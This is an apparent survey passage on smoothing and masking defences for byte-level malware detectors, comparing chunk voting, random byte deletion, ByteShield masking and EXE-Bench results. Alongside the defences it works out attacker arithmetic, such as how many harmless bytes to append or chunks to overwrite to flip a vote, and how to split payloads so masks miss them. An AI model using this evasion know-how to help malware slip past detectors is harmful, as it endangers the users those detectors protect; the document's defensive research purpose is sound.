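A sanitiser can't safely remove an added section unless it knows that the program doesn't need it. Some defences avoid this problem by classifying many pieces or altered copies of a file and combining the results, so that injected bytes can influence only some of them. Researchers call this method smoothing if the most common result decides the verdict.

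### Voting on chunks

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) train a network such as MalConv on single chunks taken from random positions in each file. To classify a new file, the detector splits it into consecutive chunks of, for example, 512 bytes and classifies each one separately. The file gets the majority label, and a tie counts as malicious.

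A malicious program of 51,200 bytes has 100 such chunks. Suppose the network classifies 90 of them as malicious and 10 as harmless. Each chunk an attacker flips by overwriting existing bytes moves one vote from malicious to harmless. Flipping 40 chunks produces a tie, so the attacker needs to flip 41.

Appending bytes adds new votes without changing the original ones. Adding 80 harmless chunks ties the vote at 90 to 90, and adding 81 gives the harmless side a 91 to 90 majority, so the attacker has to append 41,472 bytes. If the network had classified all 100 original chunks as malicious, the attacker would need 101 new ones, slightly more than the size of the program.

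A certificate is a proof that no change of a certain kind and size can alter the verdict on a particular file. It doesn't show that the verdict is correct. Let *z* be the chunk size and *p* the length of the changed block. The block can start and end partway through a chunk, so the number of chunks it touches is at most

Δ = p / z, rounded up, + 1.

If *m* chunks vote "malicious" and *b* vote "harmless", the published conditions for a certificate are

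m ≥ b + 2Δ for overwritten bytes, and m ≥ b + Δ for inserted bytes.

In the example, *m* − *b* is 80. The certificate covers one overwritten block of up to 19,968 bytes (39 chunks) or one inserted block of up to 40,448 bytes (79 chunks).

The condition for inserted bytes appears to be one vote too lenient. If the program's last chunk is partly empty, appended bytes fill it first and can flip its vote, which changes the difference between malicious and harmless votes by two. Appending 79 chunks' worth of bytes could then give 89 malicious votes and 90 harmless ones. Requiring a margin one vote larger would fix this.

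Another problem is that inserting bytes in the middle of a file moves everything after them and changes the content of every later chunk. Gibert and colleagues therefore pad the headers and each section with zeros to fill whole chunks, so that the chunks of an untouched section stay the same. But the detector needs the section table to add this padding, so the certificate for injected content depends on the file format.

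The table shows the share of test files that MalConv with 512-byte chunks classified correctly and with a certificate. No file was larger than 1 MB.

| Size of the change, relative to the file | Bytes overwritten | Bytes inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 90% | – | 43.06% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

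Gibert and colleagues also modified 500 malicious files with several attacks combined, including shifting sections, adding five new sections and appending 10,000 bytes. The undefended MalConv detected 33.0% of the modified files, and the chunk-voting version detected 85.2%.

Majority voting works less well when malware makes up a small part of its file. Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, acknowledge that they label every chunk of a malicious program as malicious during training, even if most of its code is harmless. If someone plants five malicious chunks in a harmless program of 95 chunks, a network that classifies every chunk correctly will vote 95 to 5 for "harmless". MalConv reads the whole file at once, so a few decisive bytes can be enough for it to detect the malware.

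### Deleting bytes at random

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) make many thinned copies of a file instead of splitting it. For each copy, they delete each byte with a fixed probability, such as 99.5%, and classify the remaining bytes with a MalConv model trained on similarly thinned files. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the majority verdict.

Suppose an attacker overwrites *r* bytes. The chance that a copy loses all of them is *d*ʳ, where *d* is the deletion probability. Such a copy could equally have come from the original file, so the attack has no effect on it. With *d* = 0.995 and *r* = 128, this happens in about 53% of copies. If the network classifies every copy of the original as malicious, the majority therefore survives. More generally, if it classifies a share μ of the original's copies as malicious, the verdict is safe as long as

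μ − 1 + dʳ ≥ 0.5.

Even with μ = 1, this allows at most 138 changed bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%. The detector can't try every possible deletion, so Huang and colleagues estimate a lower limit for μ from another 4,000 copies. The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy on unmodified files | Median number of changed bytes covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – |
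| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

The certificate covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and overwritten bytes, anywhere in the file. Chunk voting is much weaker against scattered changes. In the 100-chunk example, 21 two-byte changes could flip the votes of 42 chunks if every change crossed a chunk boundary, so an attacker might need to change only 42 bytes. Random deletion at 99.5% would usually cover that many.

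Few attacks on section content are that small. GAMMA, which injects harmless sections, changed a median of 2.1 MB in these tests. Random deletion at 97% reduced GAMMA's success rate from 99.2% to 54.1% on one collection of malware, but on another the rate rose from 76.2% to 100%. Huang and colleagues had more consistent results against an attack that moves pieces of the program's code into a new section. When the attacker knew the model, the attack's success rate fell from 73.8% to 56.7% on the first collection and from 94.1% to 74.5% on the second.

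Later comparisons don't always test random deletion as its inventors designed it. Gibert, Le and colleagues used a deletion rate of 3%, far below the 90% to 99.9% in the original certification experiments, so their low detection rates for the method are weak evidence against it.

### Hiding one part of the file at a time

*ByteShield* (Gibert and Manya, 2025) criticises both kinds of smoothing. Chunk voting is less accurate on unmodified files because a single chunk contains little information, and a payload as large as the program can outvote the program's own chunks. Random deletion removes malicious bytes as readily as injected ones. ByteShield instead hides one long stretch of the file and gives the network the rest.

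The hidden stretch, or mask, covers a fixed percentage of the file. It starts at the first byte and moves towards the end in equal steps, and the network classifies the file at each step. A 50% mask that moves by 1% of the file length produces about 50 masked copies, and steps of 5% produce about ten. The detector relies on one of the masks covering the payload, rather than trying to locate the payload first.

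The network also has to be trained on masked files. With 50% masks and ordinary training, the detector flagged 15.2% of harmless files when one malicious verdict was enough to flag a file. Training on masked files reduced this to 2.4%.

ByteShield flags a file if at least *T* copies look malicious, rather than taking a majority vote, and Gibert and Manya recommend setting *T* to 2 or 3. This low threshold means ByteShield can still detect malware when the payload misleads the network in all but the few copies where the mask hides it. Gibert and Manya argue that nobody would alter a harmless file to look malicious, so disagreement between copies suggests an attack. However, Kozák and Jureček altered ordinary Windows programs in just this way. With *T* = 2, an attacker could cause a false alarm by misleading the network in only two copies.

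Suppose an attacker appends 51,200 harmless bytes to the program from the chunk example, doubling its length. Chunk voting now gives 90 malicious votes and 110 harmless ones, so the malware evades detection. A 50% mask at the end of the file hides the whole payload and none of the program. With steps of 1%, the mask one step earlier leaves 1,024 payload bytes visible. If *T* is 2, the network must also recognise the malware in that copy or another one.

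Gibert and Manya tested four attacks on 500 malicious files. The attacks put content at the end of the file, between the headers and the first section, at the ends of existing sections, or in up to five new sections. The payloads were 10% to 100% as large as the original file. They began as bytes from harmless programs, which an optimiser then adjusted using up to 3,000 evaluations.

A 10% payload reduced undefended MalConv's detection rate from 98% to around 20%. Chunk voting did better against small payloads, but its detection rate fell to nearly zero with a 100% payload. With 50% masks, ByteShield detected more than 90% of files with content injected into new or existing sections, at every payload size and every value of *T* from 1 to 10.

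The next table compares the detectors on unmodified files, with *T* = 2 for ByteShield.

| Detector | F1 score | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.986 | 0.0021 |
| Random deletion, 100 copies | 0.963 | 0.1923 |
| Chunk voting, 5 to 50 chunks | 0.934–0.962 | 0.0022 |
| ByteShield, 50% mask, 1% steps | 0.986 | 0.0226 |
| ByteShield, 50% mask, 5% steps | 0.987 | 0.0064 |

These results support the criticism that chunk voting is less accurate, but the loss varies between experiments. In the tests by Gibert, Le and colleagues, MalConv's accuracy fell only from 96.96% to 96.06% with 512-byte chunks.

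ByteShield's guarantee applies only under conditions that the practical version doesn't meet. The payload must be in one piece and no longer than the mask, and the detector must try a mask at every byte position, which takes about 500,000 masked copies for a one-million-byte file and a 50% mask. The guarantee also assumes that the network recognises the malware once the mask hides the payload.

Large payloads also remain a problem. A payload as long as the original program, the largest size tested, makes up half of the resulting file, which is the most a 50% mask can cover. If the attacker adds four times the program's length, the payload makes up 80% of the file, so at least 30% of the file is payload that the mask can't cover.

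An attacker can also split a payload between distant sections so that no single mask covers all of it. Gibert and Manya found that hiding the most influential parts was often enough, but they acknowledge that any influential part left visible may still change the verdict. An attacker who knew about the masks could try to spread the influence evenly.

### Comparison with stripping

| | Stripping | Chunk voting | Random deletion | Masking |
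|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Exact for content it always removes or resets | Certain up to a size that depends on the vote | 95% confidence, usually for tens or hundreds of bytes | None with the step sizes used in practice |
| Work per file | Parse and copy the file once, then classify it | Classify each chunk once | Classify 100 to several thousand copies | Classify about 10 to 90 copies |
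| Needs correct parsing | Yes | Only for content inserted before the end | No | No |
| Large payloads | Any size, in places it clears | Must be smaller than the program | Poor | Up to the program's size with a 50% mask |
| Scattered changes | Yes, in places it clears | Only a few | Yes, if small in total | Often, but without a guarantee |

Stripping is better for overlays because it removes a payload of any size and needs only one classification, whereas voting and masking work only up to a certain payload size. Chunk voting is better for added sections, which a sanitiser usually has to keep, because it can still outvote them if they are small enough.

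A parsing error can make a sanitiser delete code that the program runs, but it does less harm in chunk voting. Padding the sections keeps all their bytes, so the error only misplaces the chunk boundaries. This can invalidate the certificate, but the network still receives the malicious code. Random deletion and masking are unaffected because they don't read the section table.

### Current standing in EXE-Bench

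Smoothing looks less effective in the 2026 benchmark EXE-Bench than in the papers that introduced it. Ponte and colleagues applied several kinds of smoothing to four networks and compared the smoothed networks with the unsmoothed ones. The table gives their robustness scores, where 1 is best.

| Network | Plain | Chunks of fixed size | Fixed number of chunks | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
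| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Smoothing made the two weakest networks more robust but BBDnn and MalConv less so. None of the smoothed versions came close to the EMBER tree model's 0.80. Ponte and colleagues suggest that GAMMA's harmless content fills many of the chunks and so decides the vote. They did not penalise the size of this content, so it can easily exceed what a certificate covers.

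The smoothed detectors were tested only on files optimised against other models, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. This should have raised their detection rates. But they used a simple majority, while Ponte and colleagues set the other detectors' thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, so the detection rates are not quite comparable.

Random deletion was also slower. BBDnn's speed score corresponds to about three seconds per file on an ordinary processor when it classifies 100 thinned copies. The chunk-voting versions of BBDnn, with fixed-size chunks or a fixed number of chunks, took about a hundredth of a second. EXE-Bench didn't include ByteShield or stripping. It also didn't measure certified accuracy, which would have needed about 4,000 copies per file for random deletion.

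### Combining stripping with voting

None of these smoothing and masking experiments strips files first. The closest is the padding step by Gibert, Le and colleagues, which uses the section table but removes nothing. Both 2024 papers on chunk voting leave finding and removing injected content to future work.

The two approaches could complement each other. If a sanitiser cuts the overlay and rebuilds the headers before the vote, appended bytes no longer add votes. To outvote the program in the 100-chunk example, an attacker would then have to put about 81 harmless chunks into sections that the sanitiser keeps. The certificate would cover appended content of any size together with a limited amount of injected content, as long as it also counted the chunks that the new section-table entries change.

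The combined detector would have to learn from stripped files, and both steps could reduce its accuracy on ordinary programs. A test of the combination would need to measure this loss for a network that receives only single chunks of stripped files.
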